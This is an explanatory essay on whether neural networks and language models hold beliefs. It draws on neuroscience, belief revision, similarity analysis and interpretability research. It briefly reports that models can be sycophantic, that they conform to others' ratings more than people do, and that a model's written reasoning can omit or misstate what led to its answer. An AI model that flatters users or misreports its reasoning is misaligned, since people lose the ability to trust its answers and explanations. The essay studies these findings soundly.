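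Trained networks can lose their ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* reports that standard networks trained on many tasks in succession eventually do little better than shallow ones, partly because many of their units become inactive. Modified training methods prevent this, but the result shows that a network won't necessarily keep learning just because its loss landscape has few places where training can get stuck.

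The result about saddle points is a good argument against the idea that a complicated mind must be full of traps, but it doesn't show that people have none, since nobody has measured the error or the curvature of a person's landscape. Carhart-Harris and colleagues call their own landscapes over-simplifications. Whether learners stay trapped also depends on how they learn. Vastola and colleagues show that a learner who plans several steps ahead can leave a shallow valley for a deeper one by accepting a larger error on the way. People can sometimes do this, as when they agree to a frightening treatment because they expect it to help.

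### Comparison with logical belief revision

Philosophers and logicians have a separate theory of belief change, called AGM after the initials of its developers, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In AGM, a person's beliefs are a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. When the person learns something new, they accept it, keep their beliefs consistent and change them as little as possible.

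Suppose Maya believes that today is Sunday, that the shop opens on Sundays and that it is raining. She then learns that the first two can't both be true. Giving up either one is a single change, and giving up both is two. Under a method that makes the fewest changes, she should still believe that it is raining and that exactly one of the other two beliefs is true, without deciding which. She accepts the new information completely, whereas the bus passengers moved only part of the way toward it.

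*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) connects this theory with networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A logical formula can express what such a network does. For example, if a network outputs 1 only when inputs A and B are both 1, its formula is "A and B". If training later makes the network output 1 whenever at least one input is 1, the formula becomes "A or B". Aravanis shows that standard operations for revising and removing beliefs can model the whole series of changes to the formula during training.

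This result explains how gradual learning can produce all-or-nothing beliefs. If a network outputs 1 when a score is above 0.5, and training raises the score from 0.42 to 0.46, 0.50 and then 0.54, only the last step changes the output, and with it the formula that describes the network. But the formula describes the network's behaviour from outside. Training changes the weights to reduce an error. It doesn't give the network a sentence to accept or ensure that the formula changes as little as possible.

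Minimal change can even be a disadvantage. Aravanis cites work by Kelly showing that strict versions of it can limit what a learner can discover and cause a kind of "inductive amnesia". Networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys knowledge of an old one. Suppose a network adds two weights, both 1, to give the correct answer of 2 on an old task. If a new task uses only the first weight and requires an answer of 0, training changes that weight to 0, and the old answer falls to 1. People forget things too, but changing their mind about one subject doesn't usually make them worse at an unrelated one. A language model can avoid this problem by learning from its prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged.

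People can also change their minds because of one decisive argument. Bayes' rule can explain a large change after a single observation. If the bus passenger trusted the observation enough to set r at 0.05, even the confident one would correct 95% of the error. But an argument may contain no new observation. It can show someone that what they already believe has a consequence they hadn't noticed. An ideal Bayesian would already have noticed that consequence, and AGM counts every consequence of a person's beliefs as something they believe. Gradient descent needs an error, and a proof supplies one only if the learner can recognise that it conflicts with an earlier answer. All three theories therefore leave out much of what happens when an argument persuades someone.

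A programmer decides which error a network should reduce, but a person may care about accuracy, comfort and loyalty at the same time. Hyland and Albarracin's model allows for these mixed goals, but it risks explaining too much. If someone's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.9 without any evidence, an extra appeal of 3.04λ fits the change exactly, and a different number would fit any other change. To test the model, researchers would have to measure what people expect to gain or lose from a belief before predicting how much the belief will change.

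## Comparing learned spaces with human brains and behaviour

Researchers can compare a network with the brain by looking at the distances between mental states in each, because the individual numbers in the network's activations have no obvious counterparts in the brain. If the network places awe near joy and far from rage, they can check whether people's brain activity for awe is also closer to that for joy than to that for rage.

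### Comparing distances

The usual method is representational similarity analysis. A researcher records a vector for each item in both systems, calculates the distance between every pair of items within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances.

Suppose a network represents awe as (4, 3), joy as (4, 0) and rage as (0, 0). Suppose also that three recording sites in a person's brain have activity levels of (1, 2, 2) for awe, (1, 2, 0) for joy and (0, 0, 0) for rage.

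| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Awe and joy | 3 | 2 |
| Joy and rage | 4 | 2.24 |
| Awe and rage | 5 | 3 |

The two lists of distances correlate at 0.96, although one system has two coordinates and the other has three. But three distances can come in only six orders, so two unrelated systems would put them in the same order one time in six. Sixty items give 1,770 distances, which makes a much stronger test. These distances aren't independent, since each item affects 59 of them, so researchers often shuffle the item labels in one system many times to see how high the correlation can get by chance.

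The method can also compare brain activity across species. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early use, in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed people and monkeys images of animate and inanimate objects, then compared the people's brain scans with recordings of single neurons in the monkeys.

A high correlation doesn't explain why two systems share an arrangement. People learn the words "awe" and "joy" partly from the same kinds of text that a language model trains on, and both systems might reflect only how people use those words. One remedy is to measure the same distances in a simple word embedding and remove what it explains. Suppose the network's distances correlate at 0.5 with the brain's and 0.8 with the word embedding's, and the brain's correlate at 0.6 with the word embedding's. The remaining correlation between network and brain is

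(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

The choice of stimuli can create a misleading resemblance between a brain and an image network. If a researcher illustrates pleasant states with bright photographs and unpleasant ones with dark photographs, the two may match because both respond to brightness.

Brain scans measure changes in blood flow, which last several seconds, so the estimated patterns for events close together in time can share noise. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows that the standard way of estimating these patterns can create similarities that aren't in the brain activity.

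### How people arrange other people's states

Tamir, Thornton, Contreras and Mitchell (2016) used this method to study people's knowledge of others' mental states, as Thornton explains in a summary of the paper. They collected 16 dimensions from existing theories, had online participants rate 166 states on them, and reduced the dimensions to four that didn't overlap: rationality, valence, social impact (how intense and social a state is) and "human mind" (how purely mental and uniquely human it is).

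On each trial, participants in a scanner then saw one of 60 states with two situations, and judged which situation would produce more of that state in another person. For embarrassment, the situations might be forgetting someone's name and accidentally snorting while laughing. The researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for each pair of states, in regions that respond when people think about other people's minds. Rationality, social impact and valence each helped predict this similarity, but "human mind" did not.

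The three successful dimensions accounted for about 47% of the variation, after corrections for noise and for a known underestimate in the method. This is an estimate for noise-free data, so the dimensions predicted less of the variation in the scans themselves. A 2020 study by the same group tested 58 possible dimensions on four combined datasets with more than 113 participants. The same three did best, and accounted for 80% of the variation that was reliable across studies.

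The vectors in these studies represent how participants think about other people's states. A participant can judge what would embarrass someone else without feeling embarrassed. Thornton proposes that people use such dimensions to predict what others will feel next. Awe and joy have similar positions, so a change from one to the other seems likely, whereas a change from joy to rage does not.

*The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* reports that the brain patterns were stable whether participants thought about themselves, someone close to them or someone distant, and whether they read about a state or saw an image. The arrangement is therefore less likely to come from one set of stimuli, although participants may have put the images into words.

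Valence is also the main dimension of Claude's emotion vectors, so brains and language models share at least this dimension. But the 2020 study found that the same three dimensions predicted distances in fastText, a word embedding like word2vec. Some of this resemblance may therefore come from ordinary word use. In *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, language representations also contributed to the brain activity behind people's social knowledge. A better test would compare a current model's activations for the 60 states with the brain scans, then remove what fastText explains.

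People might also distinguish mental states by what they lead someone to do. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* proposes that the brain pattern for a state is partly a sum of the patterns for likely actions, so the pattern for rage might include those for shouting and hitting. The evidence is mixed. Across all the brain areas that respond to mental states, similarity in likely actions predicted how similar the brain patterns were for situations, but not for mental states.

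### False beliefs and false photographs

A position on the valence dimension doesn't specify what anyone believes. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher studied beliefs in *People thinking about thinking people* (2003) by having people read stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. The prompts for Qwen2.5-14B are much like these stories.

Part of the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about photographs. In seven people, the researchers located this region with one set of stories and tested it with another. Its signal rose by 1.6% for false beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. Participants took slightly longer to answer questions about photographs, so the stronger response to beliefs probably wasn't due to difficulty. The region also responded more to stories about mental states than to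 descriptions of people's clothes or hair, so it wasn't just responding to the presence of a person.

In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell (2008) disputed that this region is specific to beliefs. He had 20 people read the same kinds of stories about beliefs and photographs, and also do a task that involved no minds. An arrow pointed to one of two boxes, a star appeared in that box 75% of the time, and the participant pressed a key to report where the star was. The part of the region that responded more to beliefs than to photographs also responded differently to correct and misleading arrows. It might therefore help people redirect their attention, either to a star in the unexpected box or from where the chocolate is to where Jenny thinks it is.

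Two neighbouring regions could also look like one in blurred scans. In the earlier studies that Mitchell reviewed, the average locations for belief and attention tasks were 7.8 millimetres apart, and his own analysis blurred the scans by about 8 millimetres. This weakens the evidence that the regions are the same, though it doesn't show that they are separate.

A meta-analysis by Krall and colleagues, summarised in *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, suggests that the front of the right temporoparietal junction is involved in both redirecting attention and thinking about minds, and the back only in thinking about minds. Researchers still disagree about the area's role, and *Contextual Updating in Attentional Orienting Relies on the Right Temporoparietal Junction* (2026) contrasts the view that separate parts have separate functions with the view that the whole area tracks changes in the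 surroundings. If the second view is right, reasoning about beliefs may depend more on general processes than the photograph experiment suggested.

### Single neurons and attention heads

Electrodes can distinguish neurons that a scan would average together. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, recorded 212 neurons near the top of the frontal lobe in 11 people as they listened to short stories. In one story, the participant and Tom see a jar on a table, and the participant moves it to a cupboard after Tom leaves. The participant has to say where Tom thinks the jar is. In a comparison story, the participant photographs the jar before moving it and has to say where it is in the picture.

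The activity of 42 neurons predicted which kind of question the participant was considering, compared with about five expected by chance. In another test, the activity of 49 neurons distinguished someone's false beliefs from true ones. The table shows how accurately classifiers could make each distinction from groups of neurons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Distinction | Accuracy |
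|---|---|
| Another person's belief or a physical fact | 83% |
| Another person's true or false belief | 78% |
| Accurate or outdated physical record, using neurons for others' beliefs | 50% |
| Participant's own true or false belief, using neurons for others' beliefs | 49% |

The first two figures come from neurons that the researchers selected because they made that distinction, so a random group would probably do worse. The other two are more informative. A classifier trained on true and false beliefs did not work on physical records such as pictures, so the neurons weren't simply detecting that something was out of date. They also responded to what Tom could know, since the classifier treated his belief as true when he watched the move through a window.

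The neurons also carried some information about the content of a belief. Classifiers had to identify whether a question concerned a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it was about an object's location or identity, and what kind of item it involved. They got all four right 36% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Their accuracy at distinguishing true from false beliefs fell from 72% to 56% when participants answered incorrectly, which suggests that this neural activity is related to how people solve the task.

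The neurons for others' beliefs didn't help to classify participants' own beliefs, even though the scans had shown similar patterns for the self and others. These results may not conflict, because the scan patterns varied with the state someone was thinking about, such as joy or rage, while the neurons' activity varied with whether a belief was true or false. Participants also had to imagine their own false beliefs, because nobody can knowingly hold one.

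Qwen2.5-14B differs from these neurons because directions taken from photograph stories also changed its answers about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues point out another difference, citing evidence that activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what a person believes but not whether the belief is true. The model's divergence heads instead respond to whether a belief is out of date, regardless of its content. People and models can therefore give the same answers while processing beliefs differently.

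This is reasonable evidence that the mechanisms differ, but the experiments are not equivalent. Jamali and colleagues recorded a tiny sample of neurons, mostly behind the areas that scans associate with thinking about minds, and did not change their activity. The brain could have a general mechanism elsewhere, and the model could have other mechanisms that are specific to beliefs.

### Changing beliefs to match other people's

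*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour, testing whether language models change their stated beliefs as people do. In an earlier experiment, 341 people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw other people's ratings, could change their own, and chose whose answers they wanted to see in future. The researchers gave 12 models each participant's demographic details and personality scores, and had the models repeat the steps in that person's place. The models' ratings therefore show how well they imitate people, not what the models themselves treat as true.

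The models' first ratings were already quite different from the participants'. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It was 0.064 between two groups formed by randomly splitting the participants, but 0.28 to 1.40 between participants and models. The best model's ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the individuals it was imitating.

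To measure social influence, Proma and colleagues correlated each change in rating with the gap between the first rating and the others' average rating. If someone starts at 1, sees an average of 3 and moves to 2, the gap is 2 and the change is 1. The correlation was 0.32 for people, between 0.34 and 0.55 for 11 of the models, and about zero for the remaining model. They conclude that models tend to conform more than people.

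Some of this correlation would appear without any social influence. An unusually high first rating is likely to be above other people's average, and the next rating will probably be lower because the first was extreme. This effect may have been especially strong in the models, since the researchers used a setting that made the models' answers more varied. A fair test would also have people and models rate each statement twice without seeing other answers.

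People also tended to choose others who agreed with them. The ratings of those they chose differed from their own first rating by an average of 0.95 points. The difference was larger for seven of the nine models that completed this step, reaching up to 1.60 points.

These results are a good reason not to use such models as substitutes for people when little is known about each person. They are weaker evidence about what language models can do, because all 12 models were open and none was among the strongest of 2026. Some differences may not be failures, because two-thirds of the statements were false, and a model that reasons before answering might disagree with them more often than people do because it is better informed.

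### Outguessing an opponent

A model can understand a story about beliefs without being able to use beliefs to make decisions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models use an opponent's likely beliefs in games. In the first game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and a computer program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The program adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds.

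The researchers fitted several strategies to the choices. Reinforcement learning repeats choices that were rewarded. Fictitious play predicts the opponent's next move from their past moves. Influence play also accounts for how the player's own choices change what the opponent expects. Some models also received a prompt to predict the employer's move and respond to that prediction.

| Player | Average payoff, from 0 to 1 | Best-fitting strategy |
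|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1 with prediction prompt | 0.56 | Influence play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | No learning strategy |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with prediction prompt | 0.45 | Influence play |

GPT-5 did about as well as people and fitted the same strategy, but this doesn't show that it reasoned the same way. A simulation of its fitted strategy switched between working and shirking 43% of the time, whereas GPT-5 itself switched 53% of the time. Gemini's results show more clearly that choices can look sophisticated even when the beliefs behind them are mostly wrong. With the prediction prompt, its choices fitted influence play even though its predictions of the employer's moves were worse than chance.

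The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. If a player has often chosen rock, a simple opponent predicts another rock and plays paper, so the player should choose scissors. An opponent that reasons one step further predicts the scissors and plays rock, so the player should choose paper.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against every type of opponent, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. This is strong evidence that it could adapt to these opponents, but it had advantages over people, who had three seconds to choose and had to remember the earlier rounds that GPT-5's prompt listed. The opponents were also programs with fixed rules, so GPT-5 could have won by finding a pattern in their moves without representing anyone's beliefs.

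### When similarity is not a distance

Comparisons based on distance also depend on whether people treat similarity as a distance. Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that they often don't. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, but most people in Tversky's experiments preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China rather than that China was similar to North Korea. Similarity between mental states may also be asymmetric, since it sounds more natural to say that irritation is like rage than that rage is like irritation.

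Tversky proposed comparing features instead:

S(a, b) = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

Suppose irritation and rage share three features, irritation has one of its own and rage has four. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the similarity of irritation to rage is 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4. The similarity of rage to irritation is lower, at 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, because the unshared features of the first item count for more than those of the second.

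Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so going from A to C by way of B can't be shorter than going directly. Tversky pointed out that people might find Jamaica similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba similar to the Soviet Union because of their politics, without finding Jamaica at all similar to the Soviet Union. In the same way, awe can resemble fear because both are overwhelming, and it can resemble joy because both are pleasant, but fear and joy have little in common.

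One reply is that people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces allow for this by giving dimensions weights that depend on context. Distances within one context obey the triangle inequality, but judgements combined from different contexts can violate it. For example, awe could be at (4, 4), fear at (0, 4) and joy at (4, 0), where the first coordinate is pleasantness and the second is how overwhelming the state is. If people give pleasantness a quarter of its usual weight when they compare awe with fear, that distance is √(0.25 × 4²) = 2. If they do the same for overwhelmingness when they compare awe with joy, that distance is also 2. With full weights, the distance from fear to joy is 5.66, which is more than 2 + 2.

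Other replies change how similarity is calculated. Krumhansl (1978) proposed adding a term for how crowded the space is around each item, which can make similarity asymmetric. Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood (2013) represented concepts as subspaces of different sizes and projected a vector onto one and then the other, so the similarity depends on the order.

Neural networks don't always use ordinary distances either. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90° break the triangle inequality, because the two shorter distances add up to 0.59 while the direct distance is 1. Word2vec gives each word two vectors, one as the target word and one as a neighbour, so the score for a pair can change when the words swap roles. Attention scores can change in the same way. Tversky's objection therefore applies to particular measures of similarity rather than to vectors in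 general.

Asymmetric similarity judgements are a problem for representational similarity analysis, which normally uses one distance for each pair of states. If people find irritation more like rage than rage is like irritation, using a single distance removes that difference, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a model shares it. Context weights could explain the asymmetry, but they can explain almost any set of judgements if researchers choose them after seeing the results. To test this explanation, researchers would have to predict which dimensions people will attend to before asking them to compare the states.

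## Can a vector be a belief?

Even if a network and a brain arranged mental states in exactly the same way, this wouldn't show that the network's vectors were beliefs. In the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny, philosophers began arguing about what else a belief needs. Several of their objections concern vectors in general, so they apply equally to the activations of current language models.

### Meaning as a position

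Paul Churchland proposed that a mental state gets its meaning from its position in a space. In one of his simplest examples, a taste is a point in a space with one dimension for each type of receptor on the tongue, and two foods taste alike if they produce nearby points. Churchland extended this idea, known as state-space semantics, to concepts in general. Each neuron in a group contributes one dimension, and a concept is a region around a typical pattern of activity. This resembles Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, except that the dimensions are the activity of neurons instead of qualities such as weight or pitch.

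Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that a theory that treats concepts as positions in a vector space can't explain how two people share a concept. If the dimensions are neurons, people with different brains have different spaces, and no position in one is the same as a position in the other. If the dimensions are qualities such as sweetness, the theory's defenders have to explain what makes a dimension stand for sweetness, which is the sort of question the theory was supposed to answer.

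Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) that we should compare the distances between positions, not the positions themselves. They trained separate networks on the same categorisation task and found similar distances even when the networks had different input formats or numbers of units. Representational similarity analysis uses the same idea.

This answers the objection about different dimensions, but distances alone don't determine what any position means. Suppose despair, gloom, contentment and joy lie at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line. We could swap despair with joy and gloom with contentment without changing any of the distances between positions. Laakso and Cottrell could match the positions because they knew which input had produced each one. Meaning therefore has to come partly from outside the space, for example from what usually causes a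 state.

Another drawback is that meaning becomes a matter of degree. If a concept is its position relative to all the others, someone who changes their mind about vaccines also slightly changes their concept of a vaccine. Two people who disagree about vaccines then have similar concepts instead of the same one. That seems tolerable, since people with somewhat different concepts of a vaccine can still disagree about whether to have one. But comparing their concepts requires a measure of similarity, and researchers have not agreed on one. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

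### Who loves whom

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different problem in 1988. Anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Anna. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are, because the same parts can go in either order. They argued that a network of connected units doesn't explain it, because the network could learn one thought without the other unless it merely implemented a system of sentence-like symbols.

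Adding vectors together clearly isn't enough. If Anna is (1, 2) and Ben is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Paul Smolensky's solution was to combine, or bind, each person with a role before adding:

S = Anna ⊗ lover + Ben ⊗ beloved

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Suppose the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role is (0.8, −0.6). Anna as lover gives a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). Ben as beloved gives (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding them gives

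S = (3, −1), (2, 1)

For "Ben loves Anna", the rows are (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), so the two thoughts now differ. To find out who the lover is in S, multiply each row by the lover role and add the results:

3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

This recovers (1, 2), which is Anna. Using the beloved role recovers (3, 1), which is Ben. Each number in S mixes information about both people, but S as a whole keeps all of the structure.

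The tables grow quickly. With 1,000 numbers for each person and 10 for each role, a simple thought takes 10,000 numbers, and making that thought part of a larger one ("Carla believes that Anna loves Ben") takes 100,000. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations compress each result to the length of the original vectors, but the parts can then be recovered only approximately.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that Smolensky had shown how a network could bind roles, but not why it would have to. A network might learn to bind Anna to the lover role and never to the beloved role. This is a fair objection if the aim is to explain why human thought is so regular, but it doesn't show that a vector can't have the structure of a thought.

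Trained language models seem to learn some form of binding. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes work by Feng and colleagues on sentences about where people live. When a model links Greg with Italy, the vectors for the two words take similar values in a small set of directions, called a binding subspace. Probes can use this similarity to recover that Greg lives in Italy, not just that the text mentions both. The ordering IDs that link a character to a drink in false-belief stories have a similar function. In both cases, though, researchers tested only a few simple relations.

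A recent model of conversation illustrates what goes wrong without roles. Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, studied groups of three people working out the weights of five coloured blocks with a balance scale. They describe a listener's resistance to a claim as friction, which is high when the vector for the claim points away from the vector for the listener's beliefs. They cite Plate's representations as an inspiration, but their experiment uses a plain vector with one number per block. In their worked example, the update comes down to

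a′ = a + |cos(a, b)| × b

where a is the listener's belief vector, b is the claim, and cos is their cosine similarity. Someone who believes that the red and blue blocks each weigh 10 grams has the vector (10, 10, 0, 0, 0). If another person suggests that the blue block does not weigh 10 grams, the claim is (0, −10, 0, 0, 0). The cosine similarity is −0.71, so the number for blue falls from 10 to 2.9. Obiso and colleagues explain that this means less commitment to the belief, not a lower estimate of the weight.

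One number has to represent both the weight and the commitment. The claim that the blue block does not weigh 20 grams is encoded the same way, as (0, −20, 0, 0, 0), and hearing it would lower the listener's number for blue to −4.1. The listener would abandon the belief that the block weighs 10 grams after hearing something that follows from that belief. Separate roles for the block, the weight and the attitude would avoid this.

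Obiso and colleagues used the final vectors to predict the weights each group settled on. The typical error was 2 to 3 grams for three groups and about 8 grams for a fourth. But every group found the correct weights, so a formula that ignored the conversation and always gave the same five numbers could have made no error.

### Whether a network has separate beliefs

Everyday psychology assumes that beliefs are distinct states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause other beliefs or actions by itself. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call this assumption propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the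 butler is lying, but Clouseau may infer it from only one of them.

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a small network trained to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training data. But no part of it stood for any one proposition, because many of its 68 connections contributed to each answer. When the researchers trained another network on the same propositions plus one more, the two networks differed throughout their connections. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief that dogs have fur caused a particular answer.

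"Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology" (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that if human memory works like the neural networks it describes, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, doesn't exist. The paper takes no position on whether human memory does work this way.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same facts. A better test would be to teach one more proposition to a network that had already learned the others.

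Chalmers describes a similar, more recent experiment on a language model. Meng and colleagues found the layers that mattered most when the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in", then changed weights in those layers so that it answered "Rome". The change affected more than that sentence, since the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If Henry believes that his keys are in the refrigerator, he should also be able to say what is in the refrigerator. The edit therefore changed something narrower than a belief, though more separable than Ramsey and colleagues expected.

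Another reply is that even if a network's weights mix everything together, the network may produce a distinct pattern of activations when it processes each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such patterns last only a moment, whereas a person may believe something for years. This is a good point about standing beliefs, but the patterns could still be occurrent beliefs. It also no longer seems senseless to ask which piece of information caused an answer, since researchers have swapped activations between stories and shown that a model's answer about a cup depended on one stored colour and not another.

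Other philosophers reject the starting assumption, arguing that when we say Henry believes something, we aren't claiming anything about how his brain stores it. Chalmers likewise holds that we can usefully attribute beliefs to a network that isn't built around them. If they are right, the eliminativist argument fails even for networks that store everything together. But the Clouseau example is hard to explain away, because we seem to think there is a fact about which belief led him to his conclusion, and that fact would have to depend on something inside him.

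### From a concept to an attitude

Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, such as its goals, its beliefs and the probabilities it assigns. This is harder than finding its concepts, because a model in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". An explanation must also identify the model's attitude to the proposition, since believing that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal.

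Suppose researchers find that the concepts of Anna, Ben and love are active in a model. Either person could love the other, the thought could be affirmed or negated, and the model could believe, want or fear it. These options multiply to give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 different mental states with the same three concepts.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding concepts, don't settle whether a vector can be a belief. They are networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million possible features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. This is good evidence that the feature represents a concept, but it doesn't represent a claim about the bridge that could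 be true or false. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so that feature may represent a trait rather than a thought.

Different methods recover different parts of an attitude. An emotion vector for fear captures the attitude but not what is feared. A truth direction can be used to classify a proposition as true or false, but the researcher has to supply the proposition. Probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello come closer to recovering a complete mental state, because they can read whether a particular square holds a black piece. When researchers changed the activations to represent a white piece there instead, the model's moves changed to match the altered board. But researchers had to train a probe for each square, using games where the position of every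 piece was known.

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal called thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, an entry might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the decision to make that move. The log would have to be limited to active or important attitudes because a complete one is impossible. Anyone who believes that it is raining is also committed to "it is raining or the Moon is cheese" and to endless similar claims. A model's written reasoning already looks like such a log, but it can omit or misstate what led to an answer.

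Role binding could in principle let a vector represent attitudes as well as concepts. A model could bind a whole proposition to a "believed" or "wanted" role, as Smolensky's scheme binds Anna to the role of lover. Nobody has shown that language models do this for their own beliefs and goals. The nearest evidence comes from work on fictional characters, in which a router selects between what a character believes and what is real when a question requires it.

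### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation would need to meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be right about things the model should know. Truth directions usually do well on simple facts. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions, where true statements also tend to be easy to verify online or accepted by most scientists. A probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would score equally well.

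To be coherent, a representation should treat a statement and its negation as opposites, assign the same truth value when the wording changes, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Truth directions do less well on this standard. In an earlier study, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of existing probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model shouldn't assign high probability to both.

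Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. The evidence on truth directions is mixed. One probe can cover many kinds of statement if it is trained on all of them, but a probe trained on one kind often fails on another. This standard is partly for the researchers' convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth differently for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

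The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation to produce its text, as a person relies on a belief to act. Steering along truth directions changes the model's answers, but often only slightly, and it doesn't always improve them.

In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (1983), Stich shows why it matters how a representation is used by imagining a tiny screen in someone's head that lists everything they believe and updates whenever they learn something. If a surgeon could remove the screen without changing how the person thought or acted, the sentences on it would be a by-product of their beliefs. To check, we could cover the sentence "Sven is an Italian" and see whether the person stops inferring that Sven loves pasta. Researchers do much the same when they remove a direction from a model's activations.

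In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model treats it as true. They gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked what the capital was. As a model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run and checked whether the resulting text named Paris or New York. They measured each city's dominance as the share of layers and positions whose activations produced its name.

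For Gemma-3-27B, the true answer led by 0.45 when there was no false claim. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence, such as "New York is a city", only reduced that lead to 0.34. Asserting it as the answer put it ahead by 0.35. The false answer's lead was larger when the claim came from an encyclopedia (0.40) than from an anonymous Reddit post (0.22). Strengthening one answer in the activations made the models choose it in 67% to 85% of cases.

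These results strongly support use, but use establishes little about belief unless the other standards are also met. The false answer's lead was largest, at 0.49, when the prompt told the model to treat the user as absolutely authoritative. A person instructed to say "New York" can comply without believing that it is the capital of France. The method also detects a city's name rather than a proposition about the city, which is the gap Chalmers describes.

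### Belief without an inner vector

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a belief inside a system. When a cat walks silently, listens and watches a gap in the wall, we say it believes there is a mouse nearby. According to dispositionalism, that belief is just a set of tendencies to behave in such ways. According to Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it captures a real pattern in what it does. Vogt (2025), in *AI and Mental States*, groups both views under ascriptionism and contrasts them with the traditional view that beliefs are distinctively human states of mind.

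On either behavioural view, a model could believe that Paris is in France even if no direction in its activations represented truth. Finding such a direction wouldn't show that the model had this belief unless the model also behaved accordingly.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, show how to measure a model's degree of belief from its output alone. They ask it whether a proposition p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, and compare them with the probabilities of disagreeing:

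credence in p = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

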